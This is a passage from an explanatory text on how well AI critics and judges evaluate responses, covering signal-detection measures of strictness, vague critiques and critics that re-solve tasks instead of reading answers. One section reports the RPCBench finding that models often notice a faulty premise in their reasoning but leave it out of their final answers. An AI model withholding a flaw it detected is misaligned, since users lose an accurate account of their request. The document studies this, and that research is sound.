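Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people notice faint signals, gives separate measures of strictness and discernment. It assumes that the critic forms an impression of how faulty each response looks. Faulty responses tend to look worse than correct ones, but the two groups overlap. The critic rejects every response that looks faultier than a certain threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the critic stricter, so it catches more faulty responses but also rejects more correct ones. Discernment is the distance between the two groups, which doesn't depend on the threshold.

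The theory summarizes a critic in two numbers, d′ (pronounced "d prime") for discernment and c for the position of the threshold:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false rejection rate)

c = −½ [z(detection rate) + z(false rejection rate)]

The function z takes a percentage and gives the point on a bell curve with that percentage of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1.

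To see where the formulas come from, let the impressions of correct responses centre on 0, those of faulty responses on d′, and let the threshold be t. The z of the false rejection rate is then −t, and the z of the detection rate is d′ − t. Subtracting the first from the second cancels t and leaves d′. The second formula, for c, gives the threshold's distance from the midpoint between the two groups. A positive c means the critic leans towards approval, a negative c means it leans towards rejection, and a c of zero means it makes both errors at the same rate.

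Applied to the judges of programming feedback in the previous section, the formulas give a surprising result.

| | Typical judge | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 25% | 53.5% |
| False rejection rate | 4% | 16.2% |
| z(detection rate) | −0.674 | 0.088 |
| z(false rejection rate) | −1.751 | −0.986 |
| d′ | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| c | 1.21 | 0.45 |

By this measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro is stricter but no more discerning, although it looks like a much better judge because it caught more than twice the share of invalid comments.

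Jain and colleagues do not calculate d′ or c. The first column uses their bounds for most judges rather than any one model's score. The formulas assume that both groups of impressions follow bell curves with the same spread. If the spreads differ, two critics with equal d′ at different thresholds may not be equally discerning.

Even so, judging by the figures, severity alone could achieve little. At a d′ of 1.07, a critic that caught 90% of faulty responses would also reject about 58% of correct ones.

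### What instructions change

Jin and Chen used three prompts to test how new instructions affect a model, which a comparison of two models can't show. In the shortest, they asked only whether the code met the requirement, yes or no. In the next, they also asked for an explanation, and in the longest, they asked for an explanation and corrected code if the answer was no. They never told the model to be severe, but asking for corrections may suggest that there is something to correct.

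On one set of Python tasks, the longest prompt reduced GPT-4o's false approvals from 19 to almost none, but raised its false rejections from 184 to 451. That is at least 14 more false rejections for each additional bug caught. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the detection rate on the same tasks rose from 93.4% to 94.6% and the false rejection rate from 58.5% to 62.3%. These rates give a d′ of about 1.29 with either prompt, so the longest prompt lowered the model's threshold for rejecting code without improving its discernment.

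The effect varies by model. On another set, asking Mistral Small for an explanation made it more lenient. Its false approvals rose from 6.7% to 14.6%, and its false rejections fell from 35.9% to 31.1%.

Explanations did not improve judgement partly because all three prompts asked for the verdict first, so the model had already decided by the time it explained itself. Mahmud tested the effect of order on three models that tended to reject too much. Asking them to trace the circuit step by step after the verdict lowered accuracy by about 1 point on average. Moving the explanation ahead of the verdict, with no request for tracing, raised accuracy by about 8 points, and doing both raised it by about 13. When critics gave the verdict first, their explanations sometimes contradicted it. Gemma 4 31B, for example, approved a module and then explained why it was buggy.

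Better accuracy still doesn't prove better discernment, as two of the three models show. The values of d′ and c are again calculated from the published rates.

| Critic and order | Accuracy | Detection rate | False rejection rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, verdict first | 78.9% | 96.5% | 38.6% | 2.10 | −0.76 |
| Gemma 4 31B, reasons first | 90.4% | 96.5% | 15.8% | 2.81 | −0.40 |
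| GPT-4.1 mini, verdict first | 71.9% | 97.4% | 53.5% | 1.85 | −1.01 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasons first | 83.8% | 86.0% | 18.4% | 1.98 | −0.09 |

Both models' accuracy rose by between 11 and 12 points. Gemma became more discerning, because it rejected far fewer correct modules without missing more bugs. GPT-4.1 mini mostly became less strict. Its d′ rose by only 0.13, about as much as it would change if the model had missed one more or one fewer bug in the verdict-first test.

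New evidence can improve discernment too. Jin and Chen built a filter that runs tests on both the original program and the critic's proposed correction. It overturns the rejection if the original passes and the correction behaves identically or breaks something, and upholds it if the original fails and the correction passes. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the first set of tasks, false rejections fell from 61.2% to 27.2% while false approvals barely changed (5.3% to 5.6%), which raises d′ from about 1.3 to 2.2. This improvement is less impressive than it looks because the correct programs were the benchmarks' reference solutions, which ought to pass the benchmarks' own tests, and a developer with equally good tests would have less need of a critic.

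### Which error costs more

The choice between two equally discerning critics depends on how common faults are and how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose the two judges of programming feedback keep the same rates on 1,000 new responses.

| | 7.5% faulty | 50% faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Extra faults that the stricter judge catches | 21 | 143 |
| Extra correct responses that it rejects | 113 | 61 |
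| Extra false rejections per extra fault caught | 5.3 | 0.43 |

When few responses are faulty, the stricter judge is the better choice only if a missed fault does more than about five times as much harm as a false rejection. When half are faulty, the stricter judge is better even if a missed fault does only half as much harm as a false rejection.

Strictness often does little harm when a developer is filtering training data. The developer can usually generate another example to replace a good one that was wrongly rejected, whereas a wrongly approved example teaches the model something wrong. But critics reject some kinds of correct examples more than others. In Mahmud's study, longer designs with several interacting parts drew the most rejections. A strict filter could therefore leave a cleaner dataset with too few hard examples.

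False rejections are more dangerous in a revision loop, because they can lead the writer to change a correct answer to a wrong one. A strict critic may therefore help a weak writer but harm a strong one, because more of the strong writer's work is already correct. Keeping the original unless the revision passes an independent check limits the damage.

Each false alarm from a critic wastes people's time and makes them less likely to heed the next alert. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) reports that curl, a widely used program for transferring data, permanently closed its bug bounty program after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%. Adding more critics did not solve the problem in that paper's own work. More than 80 AI agents, including some assigned to refute the claim, unanimously endorsed a security flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that a single practical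 test showed did not exist.

A critic that is usually wrong can still be useful if its reports are easy to check and the errors matter. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, reviewers who read the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers to a similar degree. Substantial markdowns were therefore about four times as common among the answers CriticGPT flagged, although roughly three-quarters of its reports led to no substantial change.

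Missed faults matter more when the critic filters out warnings before people see them. Some companies use language models to discard false alarms from static analysers, programs that look for bugs without running the code. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) found that the models saved much human effort, but their recall stayed below the 90% that companies expect, so people still had to do some of the checking.

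Teams can also combine critics to change the balance between missed bugs and wrongly rejected modules. In Mahmud's data, rejecting a module when either Claude Haiku 5.5 or Gemini 3.8 Flash flagged it caught all 114 bugs but also rejected 16 correct modules. Rejecting a module only when both Haiku and Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged it missed four bugs and rejected one correct module. The first rule suits a circuit that will go straight into production, and the second suits one that engineers will simulate anyway.

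## Vague feedback: criticism that names no error

A vague critique finds fault with a response without identifying a specific error. The test for vagueness is whether the critique would fit a different response just as well. "The reasoning contains a mistake and needs more care" could be said of any wrong answer to any question, while "Half of 48 is 24, not 22" applies only to a response that gets that division wrong.

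The strictest version of this transfer test uses another wrong answer to the same question. Consider four wrong answers to the question about the clips:

- A: "48/2 = 22, so 48 + 22 = 70."
- B: "48/2 = 24, so 48 + 24 = 62."
- C: "48 × 2 = 96, so 48 + 96 = 144."
- D: "48/2 = 24, so the answer is 24."

The table lists five critiques of response A, from least to most specific, and the other responses that each one would fit.

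| Level | Critique of response A | Also fits |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | "The answer is not correct. The reasoning contains a mistake and needs more care." | B, C, D |
| Kind of error | "There is a slip in the arithmetic." | B |
| Location | "The figure for May is wrong." | C |
| Explanation | "The figure for May is wrong because 22 is not half of 48." | None |
| Repair | "Half of 48 is 24, not 22, which makes 72 in all." | None |

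Only the critique that gives just a verdict is fully vague. Stating the kind of error rules out some of the other responses, as does stating its location, and a critique that stated both would fit only response A.

The re-solving critique, "24 in May, so 72", also fits all four responses because it refers to none of them. Unlike a vague critique, though, it is specific to the question. "The reasoning contains a mistake" would still fit a bad proof about triangles, but "24 in May" would not.

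The test applies only to critiques that find fault. "The answer is correct" fits every correct answer, but it leaves nothing out, because there is no error to name.

### Short, polite, incomplete or wrong

Length and politeness are poor guides to whether feedback is vague. "22 should be 24" is specific in four words, while a paragraph about the importance of careful checking could apply to any response. "Nice method, but could you look at the 22 again?" is friendly and tentative, but it still identifies where the error is.

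A critique can also be specific but incomplete. Suppose a response contained two errors, "48/2 = 22, so 48 + 22 = 60." A critic that mentioned only the division would have missed the addition error, but a reader would still know how to fix the division. The transfer test does not measure completeness, which requires counting how many of the known errors a critique covers.

A specific critique can still be false. "The response leaves out April's sales" is specific because it fits only D, but it is false of A. A vague critique such as "The reasoning contains a mistake" is true of nearly every wrong response, so the critic is unlikely to be proved wrong unless the response is correct. If the people scoring critiques penalize false claims more than missing detail, being vague is safer for the critic.

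### How Shepherd's annotators marked critiques

The clip problem comes from guidelines that Wang and colleagues wrote in 2023 for annotators producing training data for Shepherd, their small critic model. The annotators saw a question, a correct answer and a candidate answer, and critiqued the candidate. The guidelines give a good and a bad critique for each type of error, with a reason for rejecting the bad one.

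In one example, the question states that Anne is furry and that furry people are rough, then asks whether Anne is rough. The candidate answer is "Yes because Anne is rough", which skips the reasoning. The good critique supplies the two missing facts, while the bad one, "Missing steps", gives the kind of error but not its location. "The candidate output repeats itself" is also bad under the guidelines, for the same reason.

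The guidelines also label some specific critiques as bad. For the clip problem, the bad critique is "48/2=24", which Wang and colleagues reject because it offers a correction without justifying it. The label "bad critique" in such data therefore covers several different failures.

The seven-point scale that Wang and colleagues used to evaluate finished critiques has a similar problem. A score of 3 can mean either that a critique is vague about whether the answer is correct or that it answers the question itself. The team reported that SelFee, a rival model, mostly scored 3, but readers can't tell from the score which failure was more common.

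On this scale, "vague" also describes an unclear verdict rather than a failure to identify the error. A critique that clearly rejects a wrong answer scores at least 4, even if it identifies no specific error. For example, "The answer is not correct. The reasoning contains a mistake and needs more care" would score above the middle of the scale.

### Rating critiques of arguments

Vagueness is harder to judge when nobody can look up the right answer. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) contains 951 critiques of 442 short texts on topics such as ethics, philosophy of mind, politics and AI safety. Models wrote 478 of the critiques. Six people supplied 1,458 ratings, and Emery Cooper gave 946 of them.

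Each critique receives seven scores between 0 and 1. Three of them separate qualities that people easily confuse:

- Strength is how far the critique refutes the claims it attacks.
- Correctness is the share of its statements that are true.
- Clarity is how well a careful reader can pin down its meaning.

The other scores measure how central the attacked claims are, how much of the critique is irrelevant, whether the critique sticks to a single issue, and how good it is overall.

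The rubric penalizes generic points mainly by giving them low strength scores. "The position does not justify its claims" should generally score zero. The reply that a policy "could have other downsides" should too if the critic names none, because anyone proposing a policy already knows that policies have downsides. A remark about "nuanced complexities" counts as dead weight unless the critic explains which complexities matter and why. Hedging does not lower the strength score, so "X is wrong" and "X may not hold" score the same if the reasons behind them are the same.

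A generic critique can therefore earn full marks for correctness and clarity but none for strength. The remark about downsides, for example, is true and easy to understand but useless. Checking only whether a critique's claims are true would miss this problem.

A specific but false critique gets different scores. One text in the dataset tries to derive a moral duty from plain facts: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and so Bertie ought to marry her. A critic objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". The objection is clear and addresses a central part of the argument, but it is mistaken because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. The hidden "ought" is in the second premise, which commits the reader to all of her moral beliefs. Three raters gave the objection full marks for clarity, at most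 0.1 for strength and at most 0.05 overall. Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9 overall.

Cooper and colleagues measure how far two raters disagree by taking a weighted average of the differences between their scores, with half the weight on the overall score. When the reference rater scores clarity below 0.5, they compare only the clarity and overall scores, because the other scores mean little if the rater can't tell what the critic is claiming. The table compares the ratings of three raters and GPT-5, the best model they tested, with Emery Cooper's first ratings.

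| Rater | Critiques in common | Rater's disagreement | GPT-5's disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Linh Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

People agreed with her more closely than GPT-5 did, though not perfectly. The raters also met twice, for seven or eight hours in total, to discuss a separate set of 52 critiques. Their ratings differed from the final group average by 0.081 to 0.127 before discussion and by 0.058 to 0.069 afterwards, while GPT-5's differed by 0.169. Much of the initial disagreement therefore came from oversights and differing interpretations that people could sort out, but doing so took far more time than most annotation projects have.

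Models did better at ranking critiques of the same text. When a model put two critiques in the wrong order, its penalty was the gap between their human scores. GPT-5's average penalty was 0.080, less than half the 0.173 expected from random ranking. Some small models did no better than chance. Letting models reason at length before scoring made little consistent difference. It lowered Claude Opus 4.1's penalty from 0.090 to 0.086 but raised Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112.

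These results may overstate the models' ability. Cooper and colleagues warn that model-written critiques in the dataset are disproportionately weak and that their own long critiques are almost always strong, so a model could score well by recognizing the writing style. The figures also measure agreement about quality in general, not how often a model mistakes a vague critique for a good one. The newest model in the comparison, GPT-5, dates from 2025.

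### Damaging critiques one property at a time

Cen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, tested how omitting the fix weakens a critique. To collect critiques, they had a model draft captions for short videos and a trained expert write what was wrong with each caption and how to fix it. The model then used the critique to rewrite the caption. If the new caption still contained errors, the expert revised the critique and tried again. A vague critique would rarely pass this process, because "the caption contains errors" doesn't give the model enough information to correct the caption.

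The team then had Gemini 2.5 Pro damage the finished critiques in three ways:

- To make a critique inaccurate, it replaced a correct point with a false one, or added a false objection to a correct caption.
- To make a critique incomplete, it deleted a necessary correction.
- To make a critique non-constructive, it removed the fix. "The man is wearing black, not white" became "the man is not wearing white".

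They trained a model on each version of the data, then tested each model on writing captions, choosing the better of two captions, and writing critiques. The caption and critique scores range from 0 to 100 and measure how much the wording overlaps with human-approved versions. Guessing would score 50% on choosing between captions.

| Critiques used in training | Writing captions | Choosing the better caption | Writing critiques |
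|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 18.2 | 89.8% | 41.7 |
| Non-constructive | 13.4 | 67.2% | 32.9 |
| Incomplete | 12.5 | 56.6% | 28.7 |
| Inaccurate | 12.1 | 47.1% | 21.9 |

Removing the fix did the least damage of the three, but still a lot. Some of the drop in critique-writing scores is probably an artefact, because a model trained on critiques without fixes learns to omit them, so its critiques overlap less with reference critiques that include them. That doesn't explain why the model also became much worse at choosing between captions.

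The ranking of the three is less certain than the finding that they do harm. Deleting one correction and removing every fix damage a critique by different amounts, so a heavier or lighter version of either could have changed the ranking. The experiment also measured the effect on models trained on the critiques, which may differ from the effect on a writer revising a single answer.

Even the non-constructive critiques, such as "The man is not wearing white", identified the error and left out only the fix. Cen and colleagues did not test vague critiques like "some details of the man are inaccurate". These would probably do more harm than leaving out the fix alone, because the model would also have to find the error.

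### Flaws that a model detects but does not name

A critic may write a vague critique because it can tell only in general that the response is wrong. GPT-4-Turbo tends to reject wrong solutions to word problems without locating the error, which would fit this explanation. But a model may also have information about the flaw that it leaves out of the critique. In that case, training it to write better critiques could help even if it gets no better at detecting errors.

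Saunders and colleagues tried to measure this missing information in 2022. They trained each of five models to answer questions, judge whether an answer was flawed, and critique it, so each model had the same knowledge available for all three jobs. The main task was to summarize one aspect of a passage. In one example, the passage was set in the video game Minecraft, but the summary described only a medieval kingdom. The critique was "The answer should mention that the setting is a video game."

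They compared the model's abilities by using each one to choose an answer:

1. For generation, they measured the average quality of a single answer.
2. For discrimination, the model produced two answers, and they kept the one it rated less likely to contain a flaw.
3. For critique, the model produced two answers and a critique of each. People judged whether each critique was valid and how severe the flaw was, and the researchers kept the answer with the less severe flaw.

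If a model selects better answers by discrimination than by critique, its yes-or-no judgements contain useful information that its critiques lack. With only two answers to choose from, the difference between the methods can only be small. Even a perfect chooser scores 75% against a random pick from the same pair, because half the time they pick the same answer, which counts as half a win.

Discrimination did better than critique on the summaries and on a logic task, where the model had to find true-or-false values that satisfy a formula. Critique did better on six-digit addition and on multiple-choice reading questions. On the summaries, the gap stayed about the same across all five models, so the more capable models were no closer to stating everything they detected.

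This evidence for hidden knowledge is suggestive at best. A discriminator can use clues unrelated to a particular flaw. Saunders and colleagues note, for instance, that it might recognize a labeller's writing style and guess that this person's summaries tend to have problems. The critique method gets help from the people who check the critiques, because a model can propose a flaw with little confidence and still benefit if someone confirms it. The better results for critique on addition and reading therefore don't prove that the critiques contained everything the models had detected.

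More recent models often write out their reasoning before answering, so researchers can look for omissions directly. In *RPCBench*, Chen, Wu and Chang (2026) gave 11 models 4,623 requests for recommendations, each with a faulty premise. For example, one user asks for a book with a font larger than 12 points, but the catalogue doesn't list font sizes. A good assistant would point this out instead of recommending a book and inventing its font size.

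Chen and colleagues could compare the reasoning with the final answer in 31,172 cases from seven of the models. In 6,625 of them, the model identified a faulty premise in its reasoning but did not mention it in its final answer. That is 26.9% of the cases in which the model's reasoning identified a faulty premise, with a range from 19.9% for GPT-5.5 to 30.8% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

When a request lacked necessary details and the reasoning noticed this, the final answer left out the problem in 73.2% of cases. The rate was 12.5% when the reasoning noticed that a request depended on unavailable information. Some of these omissions could be reasonable choices rather than failures to report a known flaw, because a missing detail may matter too little to mention.

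RPCBench also differs from criticism in two important ways. The faults were in users' requests rather than in responses under review, and the models' job was to recommend something. A critic explicitly told to find faults has less reason to leave one out. When the final answers did mention a problem, they usually identified its cause well, with an average score of 0.84 out of 1 across the 11 models, so omission was a bigger problem than vagueness. The study shows that models can detect a flaw without reporting it, but it doesn't show that this causes vague critiques.

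### Is vague feedback harmless?

Vague feedback makes no false claims about the response, but in a revision loop it usually prompts a rewrite, which can spoil correct work.

Saunders and colleagues had models revise answers using either a critique or only a request for a better answer. Both kinds of revision helped the larger models but had little or no effect on the smaller ones. Critiques gave an advantage only when the model wrote several and used the one it rated most helpful. Without that selection, a critique was not clearly better than none, and a vague critique would presumably do no better, although a proper test would compare it with empty feedback.

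In the main comparison, a model could keep its original answer if it judged the revision worse. When the researchers removed that option, small models were exceptionally bad at revising from critiques. Vague feedback is therefore riskier in a loop that always accepts the latest version.

Some of SelFee's feedback shows how generic suggestions can lead to pointless work. Wang and colleagues found that SelFee often asked for more examples even when the response already had plenty. In one case, it called an answer about frogs' diets accurate, gave it 8 out of 10, asked for "more specific details" and concluded that revision was needed. One of the details it suggested, that some frogs eat plant material, was already in the answer. Wang and colleagues did not measure what happened when a model followed such advice.

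Vague feedback can also be mistaken for careful work, though the evidence is stronger for model judges than for people. When GPT-4 scored critiques one at a time, it rated SelFee's above Shepherd's, while human raters put Shepherd's well ahead. Wang and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4 favoring SelFee's generic suggestions, which they say seldom misled people. Their own numbers leave room for doubt about this explanation, because GPT-4 scored SelFee's critiques roughly 1.7 to 1.9 points higher than people did, but the gap was about as large for Alpaca, which mostly gave wrong verdicts, and for ChatGPT, which mostly gave correct ones. For Shepherd, the gap was less than a point.

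The human raters also saw the different models' critiques of the same answer side by side, which makes a generic one easier to spot, while GPT-4 scored each critique separately. When GPT-4 compared critiques in pairs, it preferred Shepherd to SelFee, as people did. The study therefore doesn't show that a person reading a single vague critique would notice that it was vague.

Vague criticism can mislead expert readers too. Cooper and colleagues found it hard to score critiques that only hinted at a good objection, because a rater who already knew the objection could read it into the text. Sometimes a model seemed to make a correct point by accident, but its next few sentences showed that it had misunderstood the point. The raters disagreed about how much credit the initial point deserved. A user who reads a critique as generously may credit the critic with the user's own insight.

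Vague criticism also takes more work to refute. A reader can often check a specific objection against a single line, but to dismiss "the reasoning contains a mistake", they have to check the whole response, which is the work the critic was supposed to save them.

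## Ignoring the response: solving the task instead of judging the answer

A critic ignores the response when its critique would be much the same whatever the response contained. The best-documented form of this is re-solving, where the critic works out its own answer to the question and offers that instead of examining the response. Lu and colleagues define a verifier as a function that takes a problem and a proposed solution and returns 0 or 1. A critic that re-solves either ignores the proposed solution or uses only its last line.

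The table shows four forms of the failure, each as a critique of the clips response, "48/2 = 22, so 48 + 22 = 70."

| Form | Critique | What it uses from the response |
|---|---|---|
| Own answer only | "24 in May, so 72." | Nothing |
| Comparing final answers | "The total is 72. The response says 70, so reject." | The number 70 |
| Discussing the question | "With 'half as many', find the second month first. People often forget to add the two." | Nothing |
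| Criticizing absent content | "Reject: the response doubles April's sales." | Nothing, since the response halves them |

Comparing final answers gives the right verdict here, but the critic would make the same objection to any response whose final answer wasn't 72.

Criticizing content that isn't in the response, such as code a student never wrote, overlaps with inventing faults. A single false claim may only mean that the critic misread a line. If the critic makes the same complaint about a very different response, it is probably describing a typical mistake rather than one it found in the response.

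A critic can reasonably solve the problem first and then use its solution to find where the response goes wrong. It can also reasonably check the response against a supplied correct answer, which *CompassVerifier* (2025) treats as a separate and more straightforward kind of judging. A critic that re-solves the problem makes the same comparison, but with an answer that nobody has checked.

### Reasoning models as step checkers

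In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found off-the-shelf reasoning models re-solving mathematics problems when asked to check solutions. They tested the models on the two hardest parts of the *ProcessBench* (2024) benchmark, OlympiadBench and OmniMath, which have 1,000 worked solutions each. People have marked the first wrong step, if there is one, in each solution. The researchers told the models to critique every step, then answer yes or no in a box on whether the solution was correct.

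Many outputs contained no verdict that a program could extract. In some, the model had tried to solve the problem from scratch, and its final decision was not in the required format. In others, it kept reasoning until it reached the length limit, or got stuck trying one way of checking after another. Khalifa and colleagues suspect that the models try to solve problems because of how they were trained, but they did not test this.

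These problems can occur together. One model was checking a 16-step evaluation of an infinite fraction. It found a faulty multiplication in step 6 and concluded that the solution was flawed from there on. That was enough for a verdict, but the model then calculated the fraction itself. It got √2 by algebra, which is right, and about 2.414 from a rough numerical estimate, which is wrong. It tried repeatedly to reconcile the two and made no progress.

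The team then fine-tuned each model on 1,000 examples of good checking. The table shows the share of unusable outputs before and after this training, and the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms into one number out of 100. The R1-Qwen models are small models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1.

| Model and test | Unusable, before | Unusable, after | F1, before | F1, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
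| R1-Qwen-1.5B, OlympiadBench | 51.4% | 1.4% | 5.0 | 76.3 |
| R1-Qwen-1.5B, OmniMath | 55.1% | 2.4% | 5.4 | 75.7 |
| R1-Qwen-7B, OlympiadBench | 18.2% | 1.1% | 44.8 | 73.4 |
| R1-Qwen-7B, OmniMath | 20.9% | 1.4% | 45.7 | 74.0 |
| R1-Qwen-14B, OlympiadBench | 13.3% | 2.3% | 72.8 | 87.3 |
| R1-Qwen-14B, OmniMath | 18.6% | 2.3% | 67.8 | 85.7 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, OlympiadBench | 7.9% | 15.1% | 50.6 | 73.1 |
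| QwQ-32B-Preview, OmniMath | 10.9% | 7.9% | 55.5 | 73.2 |

These figures include looping, overlong reasoning and formatting errors as well as re-solving, and they leave out every case in which a model solved the problem, compared the totals and then wrote "yes" or "no" in the box as asked. The true rate of re-solving could be lower or higher. One figure is also uncertain, because the paper gives QwQ's unusable share on OmniMath before training as 10.9% in one place and 3.2% in another.

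The 1,000 training examples came from QwQ itself. The team had it check solutions whose steps people had labelled right or wrong, and kept an output only if it gave a readable label for every step, matched all the human labels and stayed within a length limit. An output that only solved the problem would fail the first condition.

Training can improve a critic's judgement as well as the format of its output. For R1-Qwen-14B on OlympiadBench, unusable outputs fell by 11 percentage points and F1 rose by 14.5, so much of the gain may have come from delivering a verdict more often. But QwQ's F1 on the same problems rose by 22.5 even though its unusable outputs nearly doubled, so its judgement must have improved. Khalifa and colleagues found QwQ hard to train by adjusting only a small part of the model, and they expect full training to fix the remaining unusable outputs.

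The step labels seem to have been important. When the team selected examples by the overall verdict alone, they had almost twice as many (128,000 against 65,000), but a 1.5B model trained on them was a clearly worse critic. A critic can reach the right overall verdict by re-solving the problem, but matching a person's label on every step is much harder without reading the steps. That may explain part of the difference, though the looser filter also lets in other kinds of bad checking.

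### Is it a fault to solve the problem?

Having a critic solve the problem independently protects against false praise, because a critic that starts from the response may follow its reasoning and make the same mistake. *AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as error propagation, in which a plausible but wrong solution leads the critic to a wrong verdict. A critic that had already worked out an answer of 72 would be unlikely to approve 70, however fluent the explanation.

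A model's ability to judge an answer also seems to depend on its ability to solve the task. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) contains 350 pairs of GPT-4o responses, each with one right and one wrong answer to the same question. Judges saw each pair in both orders and got no credit if their choices conflicted. Four of the judges also answered the questions themselves.

| Model | Overall: solving / judging | Mathematics: solving / judging | Coding: solving / judging |
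|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.6% / 56.6% | 58.9% / 75.0% | 73.8% / 59.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6% / 64.3% | 60.7% / 66.1% | 88.1% / 64.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.7% / 56.9% | 63.3% / 69.6% | 66.7% / 50.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3% / 47.1% | 37.5% / 64.3% | 64.3% / 26.2% |

The overall figures are close partly because opposite differences cancel out. All four models judged mathematics better than they solved it and solved coding problems better than they judged them. Tan and colleagues conclude that code is harder to evaluate. Another possible reason is that a judge can easily compare two numbers, whereas two correct programs may look very different, so writing one doesn't show which of two others works. However, o3-mini at its highest setting picked the right program in all 42 coding pairs.

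The prompt may also partly explain the closeness, because it told each judge to write its own answer before comparing the two it was given. With a prompt that asked only for a preference, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 56.6% to 50.9%. That is some evidence that solving first helps, but the longer prompt also asked for an analysis of both answers, which could have helped by itself.

A critic that relies only on its own answer can misjudge a response when that answer is wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that a critic solves 60% of problems and accepts a response only if its final answer matches the critic's own. On the 40% of problems the critic gets wrong, it rejects correct responses. It also accepts a wrong response when both reach the same wrong answer. If that happens 30% of the time when both are wrong, the critic accepts 40% × 30% = 12% of wrong responses.

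| | 30% coincide | 80% coincide |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses that the critic rejects | 40% | 40% |
| Wrong responses that the critic accepts | 12% | 32% |
| Accepted responses that are correct, if 60% of all responses are | 88% | 74% |

Comparing answers is a useful filter if the critic and the author give the same answer in 30% of the cases where both are wrong, though it also rejects many correct responses. If they agree in 80% of those cases, the filter is much weaker, and d′, the measure of discernment, falls from 1.43 to 0.72. On a multiple-choice question with four options, two models that chose wrong options at random would agree a third of the time. The rate is likely to be higher when the critic and the author are the same model or closely related models, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

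The calculation assumes that the critic is equally accurate on the questions the author got right and the ones it got wrong. In practice, both models will usually do better on easy questions. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and that the critic and the author each solve 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones. Each still solves 60% overall, but seven-eighths of the author's wrong responses are to hard questions, which the critic also usually gets wrong. The critic would reject only 25% of correct responses, but it would accept about 19% of wrong ones if the two models' wrong answers coincide 30% of the time, and 50% if they coincide 80% of the time.

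A critic that solved every problem correctly but compared only final answers would avoid all of these errors, but it would still miss bad reasoning that reaches a right answer. For example, "48/2 = 22, so 48 + 22 = 72" contains two arithmetic mistakes and ends in the correct total. The olympiad solutions that Mahdavi and colleagues examined are a more serious case, because such a critic would have approved every DeepSeek R1 solution that reached the right answer by a flawed argument.

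Re-solving the task also helps little on open-ended work, where many different answers are acceptable. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, varied what judges saw alongside the text they were judging. On news summaries, showing the judge the original article increased the share of its complaints that pointed to real errors. Adding a correct reference summary beside the article removed 82% of that gain. Showing the reference alone did not help. Balanced accuracy was 55.2% with it and 56.5% without it, where 50% is chance. A reference did help on questions with a single answer.

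Kumar and colleagues tested supplied references, not summaries the judge wrote itself. But if a good reference makes a judge object to harmless differences, the judge's own summary, which might contain errors, would probably do no better. I put some weight on the measured effect and less on the theory behind the study, since only 32 of the 81 predictions the team wrote down and then tested met their targets.

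Re-solving the question doesn't locate the error, even when there is only one right answer. But a critic can make an independent check while still working from the response. Zhang and colleagues pair a critic that follows the solution forwards with one that works backwards from the final answer to the conditions in the question. In the clips example, the backward critic would subtract April's 48 from the total of 70, leaving 22 for May. Twice 22 is 44, not 48, so the response contradicts the question. Because the check uses the response's own numbers, it leads the reader to the 22.

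### Testing whether the critic used the response

As with empty praise, the simplest way to detect a critic that re-solves the task is to change the response and see whether the critique changes. Suppose the original response is the correct one, "48/2 = 24, so 48 + 24 = 72." The table shows what three kinds of critic would do after different changes to this response.

| Change | Gives only its own answer | Compares final answers | Reads the steps |
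|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the response | "72", as before | Has no number to compare | Reports that there is nothing to judge |
| Swap in "48 × 2 = 96, so 48 + 96 = 144" | "72", as before | Rejects because 144 is not 72 | Rejects because the response doubles |
| Plant an error but keep the total: "48/2 = 22, so 48 + 22 = 72" | "72", as before | Accepts | Rejects because 22 is not half of 48 |

Deleting the response is the easiest test to run, but it catches only critics that ignore the response completely. Zhao and colleagues found judges that rewarded empty inputs. Those judges come close to failing the test, but they were not solving the task themselves, since a critic that had worked out the answer would have detected that it was missing from the input.

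A swap should use a response with a different error, so that a good critic's feedback changes. A critic that compares only final answers will pass most swaps, because it correctly rejects both responses. The tester can catch this critic only by planting an error that doesn't change the final answer. Running the critic twice on the unchanged response also helps, because a model's wording and sometimes its verdict vary between runs.

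Another test is to have the critic find the first wrong step. The *ProcessBench* prompt, which *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reproduces, instructs the critic to go through a solution paragraph by paragraph and return the number of the earliest one with an error, or −1 if there is none. A critic that has only compared final answers would have to guess, with about a one in ten chance of being right on a ten-step solution. It might instead compare its own solution with the response and pick the first difference, but this fails if the response used another valid method. The test does not catch re-solving when the solution is correct, because a matching final answer is enough to justify −1.

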